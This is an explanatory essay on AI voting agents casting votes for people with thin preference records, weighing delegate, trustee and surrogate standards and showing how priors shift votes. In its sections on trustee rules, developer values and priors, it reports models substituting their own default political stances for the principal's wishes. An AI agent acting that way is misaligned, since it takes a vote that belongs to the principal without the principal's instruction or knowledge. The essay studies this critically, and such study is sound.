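# Whose preferences should an AI agent act on when it votes for someone?

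## What is a voting agent, and what does it know about the person it votes for?

A voting agent is an AI system that casts a vote in a person's name. That person is its principal, the legal and economic term for someone on whose behalf another acts. Current voting agents use a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to write replies. The model works from a record, which is everything the agent has about its principal, including instructions, answers to questions, past choices, and demographic facts such as age and occupation. The record is thin when it does not settle how the principal would vote on the question at hand. Even a long record can be thin, because ten pages on someone's views of executive pay do not settle how they would vote on a school bond.

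The idea of a voting agent appeals most where people don't have time to consider everything they can vote on. Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, an essay by a political scientist, gives as examples the state and local measures on a California ballot, the forms shareholders receive every year, and the monthly proposals of decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). DAOs are online bodies whose members vote on matters such as spending a common treasury.

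### Advising and casting

Many people already ask chatbots how to vote. Before the United Kingdom's local elections in May 2026, one in seven voters were open to using a chatbot to decide, and nearly 5 per cent had done so, according to *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let’s Regulate Accordingly* (Erikson, 2026). One in ten Dutch citizens planned to take chatbot advice for the October 2025 parliamentary election. Brazil's Superior Electoral Tribunal banned chatbot voting advice in March 2026.

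In all of these cases the voter still marks the ballot. She can question the advice, check its claims, or ignore it. When an agent casts the vote, it acts on its guess about her directly, and an error she would have caught in a recommendation becomes her vote. The distinction is less clear in practice, since someone who approves forty recommendations without reading them is in effect letting the agent vote. A workable test is whether the vote is cast if the voter does nothing.

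### From interview to vote

A working system needs few parts. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) sets out a design for people who own shares through mutual funds. The Free Systems essay describes a small system that its writer built for himself with Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic.

Both begin with elicitation, which means finding out what the person wants. Fulay and colleagues recommend asking about general background as well as views on particular policies, and adding open-ended questions to multiple-choice ones because people's reasons help a model extrapolate. They suggest asking again when views change or when a fund expects several proposals on one theme, such as climate. They think long interviews probably work best, because earlier research found that interviews made predictions of people's survey answers more accurate.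 But interviews also take the most time, and people with hours to spend on corporate ballots would have less need for an agent.

The answers go into a stored profile. Free Systems' author wrote his with Claude to summarise his philosophy of corporate governance. In it, he says he prefers transparency, is sceptical of concentrated power, and dislikes proposals that replace evidence with ideology. When a proposal arrives, the system gives the model a prompt containing the profile and the proposal's text, and asks it how this person would vote.

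Fulay and colleagues write the step as a function. For shareholder *i* with preferences *x<sub>i</sub>*, and a proposal *p<sub>k</sub>*, the model estimates

P(*y<sub>ik</sub>* = 1 | *x<sub>i</sub>*, *p<sub>k</sub>*),

the probability that the shareholder approves (*y* = 1) rather than disapproves (*y* = 0). The developer can take this number from the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible next words, or simply ask the model how confident it is. Everyone shares the same model, and only *x<sub>i</sub>* differs from one person to the next. Two people with the same profile therefore get the same estimate, however far apart they are on the matter itself. The other route is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on people's own past decisions. That can raise accuracy, but Fulay and colleagues warn that a model trained only on environmental and social votes might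 do badly elsewhere.

To turn a probability into a vote, the fund can round it to a yes or a no, or it can keep the fraction and weight it by the shareholder's part of the fund, *v<sub>i</sub>* = *s<sub>i</sub>* / Σ<sub>j</sub> *s<sub>j</sub>*, where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the sum that shareholder *i* has invested. Adding up the weighted probabilities gives the fund's estimate of support among its investors. Rounding matters a good deal when records are thin. If the model returns 0.55 for one shareholder and 0.95 for another, both count as a full yes after rounding, and nobody looking at the votes can tell which one was close to a coin toss. Keeping the fractions preserves the doubt, but it gives the first shareholder a vote that is 55 per cent for and 45 per cent against, which she would never have cast herself.

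Fulay and colleagues offer a design and a research agenda but have not yet tested the design. Free Systems' author did test his, on a proposal he chose because it was hard. A shareholder had asked Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems, at a time of controversy over the use of the company's technology in conflict zones. The agent recommended voting no. Its stated reasons were that the language of human rights covered a contested ideological matter that was outside the company's purview and lacked clear democratic support. He recognised the reasoning as his own. The test covered only one proposal, and he both wrote the profile and judged the match, so it shows how the parts fit together but little about accuracy. The system also only recommended a vote. To make it a voting agent, he would have had to let it submit the ballot, which he advises against for now because he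 considers such systems too open to manipulation and error.

### Where such agents are in use

Shareholder voting has the most developed systems for collecting individual preferences, though so far it mostly runs without AI agents. When people hold shares through a fund, the fund's manager normally votes those shares. Under pass-through voting, the manager lets the investors choose how to vote. *Voting Choice* (Malenko and Malenko, 2023) reports that the asset manager BlackRock started this in 2021 and that its competitors Vanguard and State Street followed. A bill before the US Congress, the INDEX Act of 2022, which its sponsors reintroduced in 2025, would require passively managed funds to collect instructions from all their individual investors. BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026) reports that, as of June 30, 2026, $3.96 trillion in assets were eligible for its programme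 and the owners of about $923 billion were using it.

Investors can express only coarse preferences. Vanguard, for example, offers five voting policies. One follows the recommendations of each company's board, another copies the votes of other shareholders in proportion, and a third applies the fund's own policy, which is also the default. The other two come from proxy advisers, firms that research company ballots and recommend votes. The Egan-Jones policy rejects environmental and social proposals unless they contribute directly to revenue, while the Glass Lewis policy favors environmental and social disclosure. None of the five suits someone who wants more disclosure about pay and less about climate. Fulay and colleagues want AI agents to fill this gap by estimating an investor's preference on each proposal, so that the investor doesn't have to choose a bundle.

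The best-known claim that an AI already votes at scale concerns JPMorgan. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) wrote that the bank's asset-management arm had dropped the two dominant proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, and would "rely solely" on an AI-driven platform called Proxy IQ. Other accounts describe a smaller role for the platform. According to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that it assists with votes on US companies and gives recommendations to portfolio managers. The internal memo quoted in The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* describes it as a tool for gathering and analysing data from more than 3,000 annual meetings.

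The company's own publications support the modest version. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) describes an in-house voting tool that supports the staff who decide, along with AI that helps to assess filings and summarise research. Since April 1, 2026, the firm has used no outside proxy research on US companies, except where a conflict of interest or a legal rule requires it to hand the vote over. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global proxy voting guidelines* (2026) say that portfolio managers, analysts and stewardship specialists decide votes in the best interest of clients, applying house rules that they may override. The process starts from the firm's policy, and clients' own opinions appear mainly as a potential conflict, when clients want votes that would further their interests but depart from that policy. On this description, Proxy IQ advises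 professionals and is not a voting agent with a record of any one person.

The same technique works with either kind of content. In a second experiment in the Free Systems essay, its author replaced his own principles in the prompt with those of ISS and compared the model's recommendations with ISS's on 35 real shareholder proposals. They agreed on more than 90 per cent, although small changes in the wording of the instructions affected the figure noticeably. As an adviser with a published policy and a long list of past votes, ISS has an unusually full record.

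The evidence on voting agents is weaker outside company ballots. Free Systems says that NEAR, a blockchain project, is building AI agents for DAOs, but it doesn't say how many votes such agents have cast, so it supports only the claim that they are under development. Its author also discloses consulting income from a16z crypto, an investor in the field. On deliberation platforms, such as the experimental HABERMOLT, agents take part in the discussion as well as the decision.

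### Why thin records are normal

California's November 2024 ballot had ten statewide propositions, along with contests for state legislators, judges, school boards and water districts. The official guide was 128 pages long. Free Systems reports that most voters its author knows study the top of the ballot, skim a few propositions, and then guess or leave blanks. An agent that interviewed one of these voters for an hour would learn their views on perhaps a handful of the items, because the voter has no views on the rest.

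Company ballots are far longer. J.P. Morgan Asset Management voted on 100,672 proposals in 2025, and BlackRock's stewardship team voted on 154,110 in the twelve months to June 2026. Nearly half of BlackRock's total concerned directors and boards. Only 982 were shareholder proposals on governance, social or environmental issues, and 146 of those dealt with climate and natural capital, about one in a thousand of all the proposals BlackRock voted on. Even a complete record of someone's past votes on such ballots would include very few on climate.

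Few investors build up a record of their preferences either. One person's stake is usually too small to justify the hours it takes to read the documents, as Fulay and colleagues point out, so most people sensibly don't vote. In research that Vanguard cites, 57 per cent of investors wanted to take part in voting programmes. By September 2026, participation in Vanguard's own programme had risen more than sixfold to over half a million people, which is still only a little over 2 per cent of the nearly 22 million investors it lists as eligible (Vanguard, 2026). Vanguard has a programme to promote, but the gap between the two percentages is too wide for that to explain much of it. Even the investors who take part reveal little, because choosing one policy out of five adds only a single entry to their record.

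Not voting can also be the better choice. In Malenko and Malenko's model, a proposal has a common value, such as its effect on the company's cash flow, and a private value that differs between investors according to what they care about. When only the fund manager has information about the common value, investors with moderate private values leave the vote to the manager, and those with strong ones vote for themselves. Votes from uninformed people with strong preferences can then leave investors as a group worse off. An agent would change who takes part, because it can read every proposal and answer each one. A person with no particular view, who would have left the matter to the fund, would then have a vote counted that expresses a preference she may not have. A lack of information doesn't reliably stop a model from answering, either. When Erikson tested chatbots, they suggested candidates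 to watch after she had told them very little about herself.

### Maya's ten proposals

Maya is an invented member of a pension fund that lets its members direct votes on ten shareholder proposals. She has handed the task to a voting agent. Real retirement plans have moved part of the way towards this. Vanguard (2025) reported that plan sponsors representing more than 100,000 participants joined its programme that year, but the sponsors chose for their participants.

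One of the ten proposals would have a company publish its suppliers' greenhouse gas emissions. Maya has never spoken about climate, but three entries in her record could matter. She has told the agent that she favours transparency and that she distrusts concentrated power, and she once opposed a costly reporting rule.

Maya's support for transparency seems to favour a yes, since the proposal is about disclosure. But people who say they want transparency often mean it about something specific, such as pay or political donations, and the agent does not know what Maya meant. Her opposition to the reporting rule points towards a no if she objected to the expense, because a company must collect these figures from many other firms. If she objected to something particular in that rule, the agent can infer almost nothing from her opposition. Her distrust of concentrated power could support either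 vote, because publication gives outsiders a check on a large company but also gives the company a reason to demand data from small suppliers who can hardly refuse.

Free Systems' author gave his agent the same two values, and it recommended voting no on a proposal that also requested a report. Its reasons relied on the third line of his profile, a dislike of ideology in place of evidence, which Maya's record doesn't include.

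## Whose values could the agent act on?

How much Maya's remark about transparency matters depends on what her vote should reflect. If the agent's job is to vote as she would have voted, the remark helps it predict her choice. If its job is to look after her pension, the remark hardly counts, and the agent should study how the proposal would affect the company's value. Political theorists, lawyers and medical ethicists have long argued over how one person should act for another, and their answers supply most of the standards that a voting agent could use.

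| Standard | What the agent would have to work out about the emissions proposal |
|---|---|
| What the principal authorised | Has Maya told the agent, expressly or by implication, how to vote on this? |
| The predicted vote | How would Maya vote if she filled in the ballot herself? |
| The informed preference | How would she vote after learning what such reports cost and achieve, and thinking it over? |
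| The principal's interests | Which result would leave Maya better off? |
| The views of similar people | How do people like Maya vote on such proposals? |
| The values of the model or its developer | Which result does the model, or the company that trained it, favour? |
| The good of everyone affected | Which result is best for all the people it touches? |

Two of these have names in political theory. Under the delegate rule, the agent casts the vote it predicts the principal would cast. Under the trustee rule, it votes for what it judges to be in her interest, even if her opinion differs.

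### What Maya authorised

A very cautious agent would vote only where its principal had told it how. Maya would then never be recorded as taking a position she hadn't taken, and she could check any vote that looked wrong against her instruction. But Sitkoff (2013), writing about agents who handle other people's wealth, observes that a principal can rarely spell out in advance what the agent should do in every future circumstance. Maya hired an agent because she didn't want to study ten proposals, and writing an instruction for each would be about as much work as voting herself. Since she has said nothing about suppliers' emissions, this agent would leave that item blank.

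The common law of agency gives the agent more latitude. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American law, defines agency as a relationship in which two people agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and subject to her control. Under section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* reprints with examples, the agent may do what the principal designates or implies through her words and conduct, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving her objectives. The agent's authority depends on what it reasonably understands her wishes and objectives to be when it decides how to act. In the casebook's example, someone you ask to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at your expense but not a games console.

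The section also covers unclear wording. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, it is reasonable for it to interpret the phrase that way. If it doesn't know, it must read the phrase as a reasonable person in its position would, given the context, the facts it has notice of, and its duty of loyalty to her. If Maya had explained that by "transparency" she meant executive pay, her agent could not apply the word to emissions, but she never explained it. She authorised the agent to submit a ballot by handing over the ten proposals, but a reasonable reader of her record would see that it supports both a yes and a no on this proposal.

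The Arizona Court of Appeals considered what an agent should do with ambiguous instructions in *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (1970). William Gardenhire had sold his share of some land, and the buyers were paying in monthly instalments of $200. He told the title company handling the money to pass his part of each instalment to his former wife as child support. The buyers then paid off the whole balance early, and the company sent her $9,749.31. Gardenhire sued. His instructions described monthly support, which suggested that she should not receive a lump sum. But they also allowed for all his money from the sale to go to her, and the contract let the buyers pay early. The court found the instructions ambiguous and held that the company should have called him before paying. It relied on an older version of the Restatement, under which an agent who should realise that the instructions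 have conflicting interpretations ordinarily has no authority to act until it has asked. An agent that had no notice of the facts behind the ambiguity can act in good faith on its best reading.

This rule also works well for voting agents. A language model that reads Maya's three entries can detect that they conflict, and sending her a message is easier than reaching Gardenhire was in 1963. The main difference is that a voting agent would need to ask more often. The title company faced one surprising event during one contract, whereas an agent with a thin record will face conflicting readings on much of the ballot. If it asked Maya about all of them, it would hand the work back to her.

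Agency law is also closer to the delegate rule than to the trustee rule. In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015), who was responsible for drafting the Restatement as its Reporter, describes an agent as an extension of the principal, in contrast to fiduciaries who act as substitutes and must pursue someone's best interests. The agent must interpret instructions as it reasonably understands the principal would wish at the time it acts, and the principal can change them at any point. DeMott also discusses *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, in which the US Supreme Court held that the sponsors of a California ballot initiative were not agents of the state's people, partly because they answered to no one and decided for themselves what to argue. By the same reasoning, a system would not legally be Maya's agent if it voted for her on its own view of what was good and gave her no way to instruct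 or stop it. It is doubtful that software can be anyone's legal agent, since the definition requires the agent to consent, but the company that runs the system can consent, and the rule is still a good guide to reading instructions.

### What Maya would choose

The predicted vote draws on Maya's instructions and on whatever else the record shows about her. Its appeal is that the vote remains hers. Elections count people's choices without checking whether they are wise, and an agent that casts the predicted vote doesn't check either, so it needs no theory of what is good for her. Maya can also check the prediction by reading the proposal and comparing her own answer with the agent's.

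With a thin record, however, there may be little to predict. Maya might well have skipped the emissions item, followed the board's recommendation, or ticked a box without reading. The most accurate agent would leave the item blank if she would have, and would repeat her mistake if she would have misread the proposal and voted for the opposite of what she wanted. It seems odd to want an agent to copy such a mistake. *The Concept of Representation* (Pitkin, 1967) makes a similar point about human representatives. Acting for another person is different from playing him on a stage, so it must involve more than imitation.

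Maya opposed the reporting rule, so an agent that gives more weight to her actions than to her general statements about her values would probably predict that she would vote no, but one that relies more on those statements could reasonably predict a yes.

Maya's informed preference is what she would want if her mistakes were corrected and her aims stayed the same. Suppose she would vote no because she thinks every small supplier would have to hire someone to produce the figures, but the company could estimate most of the figures from purchasing records it already holds. If she objected only to the expense, she would vote yes once she knew this, and a no vote would defeat her purpose. An agent that had read the proposal but didn't tell her about the cheaper method would serve her badly, even if it predicted her vote accurately.

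But nobody can observe the informed Maya, and the agent has to decide what she would learn. Ten pages by climate scientists might lead her to one vote and ten pages by small manufacturers to another, even if every statement in both were true. The reading might also change her values, perhaps making her care about climate for the first time, and it is then hard to say whether the agent has discovered her preference or created a new one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "extrapolated volition" is a broader version of this idea. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the values that people would hold if they were better informed and more rational and had more time to deliberate.

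Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* reports on thirty Stanford undergraduates who trained agents to vote for them. On many issues, the people involved were not sure what they thought. Sometimes Claude, the model they used, wrote down a principle that felt right once they saw it, and at other times they felt that they were letting it think for them. The paper concludes that an agent must "interpret our values without quietly replacing them with its own". A person can at least read the principle and reject it, as the students could. A voter can also read the facts and then tell the agent what she prefers, so that it has to guess less of her informed preference, but this takes up time she wanted the agent to save her.

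### What would be good for Maya

The best-known defence of the trustee rule is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given in November 1774 after the city elected him and Henry Cruger to Parliament. Cruger had just told the voters that their instructions ought to bind him. Burke disagreed, though he granted that a representative should give great weight to his constituents' wishes and always put their interest before his own. He argued that a representative owes them not only his labour but his judgment, and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion."

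Burke argues that making laws is a matter of reason and judgment. If it were a matter of will, he says, the voters' will ought to prevail over his. He objects to binding instructions because they put the decision before the discussion, and the people who decide may be three hundred miles from those who hear the arguments. He also argues that Parliament is the assembly of one nation with one interest, not a congress of ambassadors who each fight for their own side. A member must therefore resist even his own city if it wants something plainly opposed to the good of the rest. Burke acted on this view and lost support for it. According to the editor's note to the speech, his constituents were so discontented by 1780 that he could not have won again, so he withdrew and took a safe seat from a patron.

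Burke's point about distance has some force for Maya. Her agent has read the proposal and she hasn't, much as a member of Parliament heard debates that his electors, three hundred miles away, did not. But the agent can message her about the proposal, and most company ballots involve no debate for her to miss. A more serious obstacle is that Burke was defending what an elected member does with his own vote in Parliament, whereas Maya's agent holds the elector's vote. Even on Burke's account, voters choose for themselves in an election. A trustee rule for voting agents needs the further claim that this choice should also yield to someone else's judgment, and Burke gives no argument for that.

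A better defence of the rule is that people already hand decisions to doctors, lawyers and fund managers because they want a good result and know that others understand the matter better. Maya gave her agent the votes attached to her pension, and it is reasonable to assume that she wants the pension to do well. The agent should therefore vote no if the report would cost money without giving investors useful information, and yes if it would show that a supplier's emissions exposed the company to new taxes, whatever Maya thinks of climate policy. A trustee rule also lets the agent use knowledge that Maya lacks.

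The objection is that someone must decide what Maya's interests are. She is a saver, but she will also live with the effects of climate change, may work for a small supplier, and may care about things that bring her no benefit. The agent has to weigh these, and if it has little record of her views, the weights will come largely from the model. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues found signs of this in an experiment in which trustee-style predictions moved towards the models' own default stances on contested issues.

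Pitkin finds a theory of interests behind the speech. She writes that interest, for Burke, has an "objective, impersonal, unattached reality". It belongs to something like trade or agriculture, so someone who understands trade can represent its interest without asking any particular merchant. Some of Maya's interests are like that, since a larger pension is better for her than a smaller one. But her interest in a say over how companies treat their suppliers depends on whether she cares about it, and the agent can't use expertise to find that out.

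Pitkin's "mandate–independence controversy" is the dispute over whether representatives should do what their constituents want or what seems best for their constituents' welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes the two demands as contradictory and reports her advice that theorists should not try to reconcile them. She thinks both sides are partly right, because a representative who never used his own judgment would not be acting, and one who constantly overrode his constituents would not be acting for them. He may depart from their wishes, but he then owes them a good explanation. A voting agent could meet that condition more easily than a member of Parliament, because it can write to each principal before the vote. If Maya reads the explanation and lets the vote stand, very little of the conflict remains, but an explanation she never opens does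 not make the vote any more hers.

### When a patient cannot decide

Families and doctors often have to make decisions for a patient with little evidence of what the patient would want, and the stakes are higher than in a vote. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* describes the order of standards that most statutes set for the surrogate, the person who decides when the patient no longer can. If the patient left an advance directive, a document stating which treatments they would want or refuse, the surrogate follows it as far as possible. Without a directive, the surrogate makes a substituted judgment, which means working out what the patient would have decided. If that is impossible because the patient never expressed a relevant preference or the surrogate doesn't know of one, the surrogate acts in the patient's best interests. This is a general standard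 that includes reducing suffering and recovering physical capacities, and it draws on what a reasonable person would want.

Substituted judgment corresponds roughly to the delegate rule. *An Ethical Façade?* traces the standard's justification to respect for self-determination, and quotes the bioethicists Beauchamp and Childress, who thought it unfair to take away people's decision-making rights merely because they are no longer autonomous. Courts have applied the standard even when there was little evidence of what the patient wanted. A court applied it to Earle Spring, who had never clearly said whether he would want treatment, though his family believed he would have stopped it. Critics reply that surrogates often predict patients' wishes wrongly. *Dialysis decisions concerning cognitively impaired adults* reports that some think these errors undermine the respect for autonomy that was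 the reason for predicting those wishes.

The best-interests standard corresponds to the trustee rule, and ethicists have tried to keep it separate from substituted judgment. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* points out that if a person's best interests were just their preferences, the two standards would be the same. The advantage of separating them is that nobody has to guess at a choice the patient never made. English law nevertheless mixes them. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, whoever determines a patient's best interests must consider the patient's past and present wishes and the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence them. *Can 'Best Interests' derail the trolley?* quotes Lady Hale's judgment in *Aintree v James*, in which she tells decision-makers to put themselves in the patient's place and ask what his attitude would be. The article calls the choice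 between the two standards a false dichotomy.

If Maya's agent followed the American order, it would first look for an instruction on emissions and find none. It would then try to reconstruct her choice from her preferences, find only ambiguous ones, and move on to her best interests. It would therefore switch from the delegate rule to the trustee rule when it knew least about her. That is tolerable in medicine, because almost everyone wants less pain and working limbs. But asking what a reasonable person would want does not help with a contested ballot item, since reasonable people vote both ways. The English mixture fits Maya better because her agent would try to judge her good by her own values, though it would still have to find out what they are.

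The larger difference is that Maya can usually answer, while an unconscious patient cannot. The medical order of steps is for people who have lost the capacity to decide. For a voter, the first step is to send her a question instead of looking for an advance directive. The later steps matter only if she hasn't replied by the deadline. Even then, her silence differs from a patient's, because she could have answered and may have decided that she would rather not vote on this. The agent can also leave the item blank, whereas a doctor who does nothing has still made a decision about treatment.

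Capacity also matters when deciding whether to follow old instructions. *Psychiatric Advance Directives* argues that instructions people write while well should override what they say during a mental health crisis, when they may make choices that conflict with their own conception of the good. The argument applies only while the person cannot give valid consent, so it gives a voting agent no reason to hold Maya to the profile she wrote last year if she has since changed her mind. Agency law also requires an agent to read its instructions in light of the principal's present wishes.

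The medical literature is more useful on how to choose a surrogate. Under the criteria in *Surrogate Decision-Making in Carceral Healthcare*, a surrogate should know and care about the patient, have few serious conflicts of interest, and be someone the patient would share private information with and want to decide for them. Maya may have spent only twenty minutes with her agent, and the company that runs it may have conflicts of interest because of its own shares or customers. A friend who knew her well would meet the criteria far better, but would probably not read ten shareholder proposals.

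### Other people's views

When Maya has said nothing, the agent can look at how people like her vote. Suppose 70 per cent of the fund's members of her age, occupation and region supported similar disclosure proposals. If the agent knew nothing else about her, voting yes would match her own vote about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin flip.

The views of similar people are useful evidence for predicting Maya's vote, though they should count for less as the record grows. But they are a poor standard for how the agent should vote. An agent that aimed to vote as Maya's group votes would still vote yes after she had told it she disagreed, and it's hard to think of anyone who would defend that. The group figure is also least accurate for the people who most need a vote of their own. The 30 per cent who differ from their neighbours would get the majority's vote every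 time, and the agent would have no warning because they look the same on paper. Maya also belongs to more than one group. Her age might suggest a yes and her job at a small manufacturer a no, so whoever picked the categories would largely decide the vote. She could also fairly object that "women in their forties tend to support this" is no reason for *her* to support it.

There is a case for acting on the values of the model or its developer, though they look like the least defensible candidate. When the record of a person's preferences is thin, some judgment has to fill the gaps, and it is better to disclose that judgment. Investors already accept this when they choose a proxy adviser's voting policy from a menu, because they know roughly what the adviser thinks and leave the details to it. Political scientists describe something similar in legislatures, where voters may select a "gyroscopic"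 representative, who already shares their outlook and follows his own convictions without needing instructions or the threat of defeat. If a developer published how its model votes when it has little information about the principal, and Maya chose the model for that reason, she would be deciding to let the model's values influence her vote.

Usually she has made no such choice. She may have taken the agent that came with her pension account without knowing its default stances. The developer may also gain from the result if, for example, the company on the ballot is its customer. DeMott explains that a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach the agent's duties, but only to a specific act or a type of act that the principal can reasonably expect. The agent must first disclose the facts that would affect the principal's judgment. A sentence in the terms of service about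 the developer's values would have trouble meeting that test. On the emissions proposal, the model's own position would probably be yes, since the models that Fulay, Zhu and colleagues tested all favoured restricting carbon emissions. Maya might agree, but the agent would have voted yes without consulting anything she had told it.

### What a vote is for

All of this assumes that the agent should serve Maya, either her choice or her advantage. Yet most of the people the emissions proposal affects own no shares in the company. They include the suppliers' workers, their neighbours and anyone exposed to a changing climate. A vote gives the voter a little power over other people, and according to one old view she ought to use it for their good as well as her own. Burke applied this view to electors as well as to members of Parliament. He praised his supporters in Bristol because they wanted to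 choose representatives for the city and the country at large, "and not for themselves". If citizens ought to vote this way, the agent should not simply work out which result would leave Maya richest.

It doesn't follow that the agent should vote for its own view of the common good. People disagree about the common good at least as much as about their own interests, and elections are one of the ways they settle the disagreement. Also, if the right vote on a proposal depended only on what is best for everyone, it would be the same for every principal. Maya's agent and her neighbour's would cast identical votes without needing either person's record, so the fund could get the same result by querying the model once, without involving its members.

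Rehfeld (2009) argues in *Representation Rethought* that the dispute between trustees and delegates combines three separate questions: whose good the representative aims at, whose judgment he relies on, and how far he responds to sanctions such as losing the next election. With two possible answers to each, there are eight types of representative instead of two. Burke aimed at the good of the nation, relied on his own judgment, and accepted defeat in Bristol as a result. The familiar delegate aims at his constituents' good, relies on their judgment, and responds to the threat of losing their votes. A representative can follow his constituents' judgment without pursuing their private advantage, but this is easy to miss because the two usually occur together.

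An agent can aim at the common good and rely on Maya's judgment of what that is. For a voting agent, this is probably the most important of the eight combinations. If Maya votes out of concern for others, her predicted vote already reflects that concern. If she thinks that companies should answer for pollution in their supply chains, even at some cost to her pension, a faithful agent votes yes. Her neighbour may be just as public-spirited but think that the reports would ruin small firms without helping the climate, so his agent votes no. An agent that follows the delegate rule votes selfishly only if its principal does. If it corrected such a principal, it would be doing what Burke did, and it would need a much stronger argument than he gave, because the vote belongs to the principal.

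Sanctions carry over least well from politicians to AI agents. A politician who ignores his voters risks his career, and that risk affects how he votes, but a language model has no career to lose. Maya can dismiss her agent, and enough dismissals would worry the company that sells it. But she would first have to find out how it voted, and she hired it so that she would not have to follow the details. The power to instruct the agent before it votes, which agency law requires, protects her better than the power to punish it afterwards.

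Rehfeld's distinction between aims and judgment also changes what the agent should ask her. She may think she should use her fund's votes only to help it pay pensions, and keep her views on climate for general elections. Or she may think that owning part of a company makes her answerable for what it does. As a saver who dislikes needless expense, she would lean towards voting no on suppliers' emissions, but as a citizen who wants large companies to be open about their effects, she would lean towards yes. The same three entries in her record could support either vote. Asking what she thinks the votes are for would help with all ten proposals, while asking about emissions would settle only one.

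## What decides the vote when the person has said little?

Suppose Maya's agent asks what she thinks the votes are for, and she doesn't answer before the deadline. If the agent votes anyway, it has to start from some assumption about what she wants, and her three ambiguous entries may do little to change that assumption. The agent could assume that she would vote as other members of the fund do. It could also start from the model's own opinion of emissions reporting, which has nothing to do with her.

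### How a starting assumption can outweigh the record

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much this assumption matters. The formula is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability of a yes divided by the probability of a no:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the agent's odds before it reads Maya's record, and the posterior odds are its odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the record favours one vote over the other. Suppose 20 per cent of the members who would vote yes on the emissions proposal have a record like Maya's, compared with 30 per cent of those who would vote no. Her record then favours a no by 1.5 to 1, so the likelihood ratio for a yes is 2/3.

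If 40 per cent of Maya's fellow members would vote yes, then out of every 1,000 members, 400 would vote yes and 600 would vote no. Of these, 80 yes voters and 180 no voters have a record like hers. That means 80 of the 260 members with such a record, or 31 per cent, would vote yes, so the agent votes no.

Now suppose the agent ignores the other members and starts from the model's own inclination, which puts the chance of a yes at 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. The agent reads the same three entries and gives them the same weight, so it multiplies these odds by 2/3. The result is about 2.7 to 1, or a 73 per cent chance of a yes, and the agent votes yes.

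| Starting chance of a yes | Record favours no by 1.5 to 1 | Record favours no by 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (from fellow members) | 31%, votes no | 7%, votes no |
| 80% (from the model's own stance) | 73%, votes yes | 31%, votes no |

The last column is for a much clearer record, such as one in which Maya had voted against a nearly identical proposal. The starting point still changes the probability by 24 percentage points, but not the vote. An agent that starts at 80 per cent votes no only if the record favours a no by more than 4 to 1. For an agent that starts at 95 per cent, the threshold is 19 to 1. Under the delegate rule, an agent with the wrong starting point can get most of its votes wrong. If 40 per cent is the right figure for this fund, the agent that starts at 80 per cent will vote yes for everyone with Maya's record, although 69 per cent of them would have voted no.

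This framework describes how the agent behaves. It doesn't imply that a neural network stores a prior and does calculations with it. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) applies the same framework to invented characters, where the language model infers a character's traits from a description, which serves as the evidence. Even when a description gave little beyond age, gender and occupation, the model produced someone with a distinctive personality, so an agent that knows little about a person may still give a specific answer.

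Real models also depart from Bayes' rule. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, gave three families of open-weight models short profiles of adults in Chile, France and Brazil, and asked them to choose between the same pairs of policies as those adults had. Swapping the order of the two policies changed between 12 and 31 per cent of the models' answers. The order carries no information about the voter, so a Bayesian agent would ignore it. When an agent knows little about a voter, the order of the options in its prompt may decide some votes.

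The prior doesn't have to be the model's own opinion either. *PrivacySIM* (2026) includes a summary of how GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, reasoned when it had to answer questions about health privacy as a person it knew nothing about. It decided to simulate "a generic person with moderate privacy attitudes". That is only one example, but it would be a sensible way to start under the delegate rule if the model's generic person resembled the people it was voting for.

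Data on how those people vote would be better. In the Chilean part of Fuentes-Jofre and Candia's study, a simple rule picked whichever policy was more popular with other Chileans, whoever the voter was. It matched 67.9 per cent of the choices held back for testing. Adding the voter's demographics raised this only to 68.7 per cent. The language models had the profiles but not the other voters' choices, and matched between 53 and 61 per cent. The models were fairly small, and larger ones may do better. Still, a fund that knows how its other members have voted on similar proposals could give its agents that figure, and Maya's agent would then start from 40 per cent.

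### Which way models lean

A model's default stance is the position it takes on an issue when it has no information about any principal. To find the default stances of Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues asked each model whether it would support a policy and whether the policy would benefit society, and required a yes or no answer. On ten contested topics in American politics, the answers were mostly liberal. All four models supported universal healthcare, more immigration, a government pension for everyone over 65, and housing for homeless people. But the answers also depended on wording. Claude Sonnet said no to raising the minimum wage and no to keeping or lowering it, so its default stance on that issue is unclear.

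GPT-4o came out in 2024, and developers have changed their models a lot since then. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) reports that studies consistently find a left-of-centre tendency in most leading models. Some studies place xAI's Grok with this majority, but another found it to be the only right-leaning model among eight.

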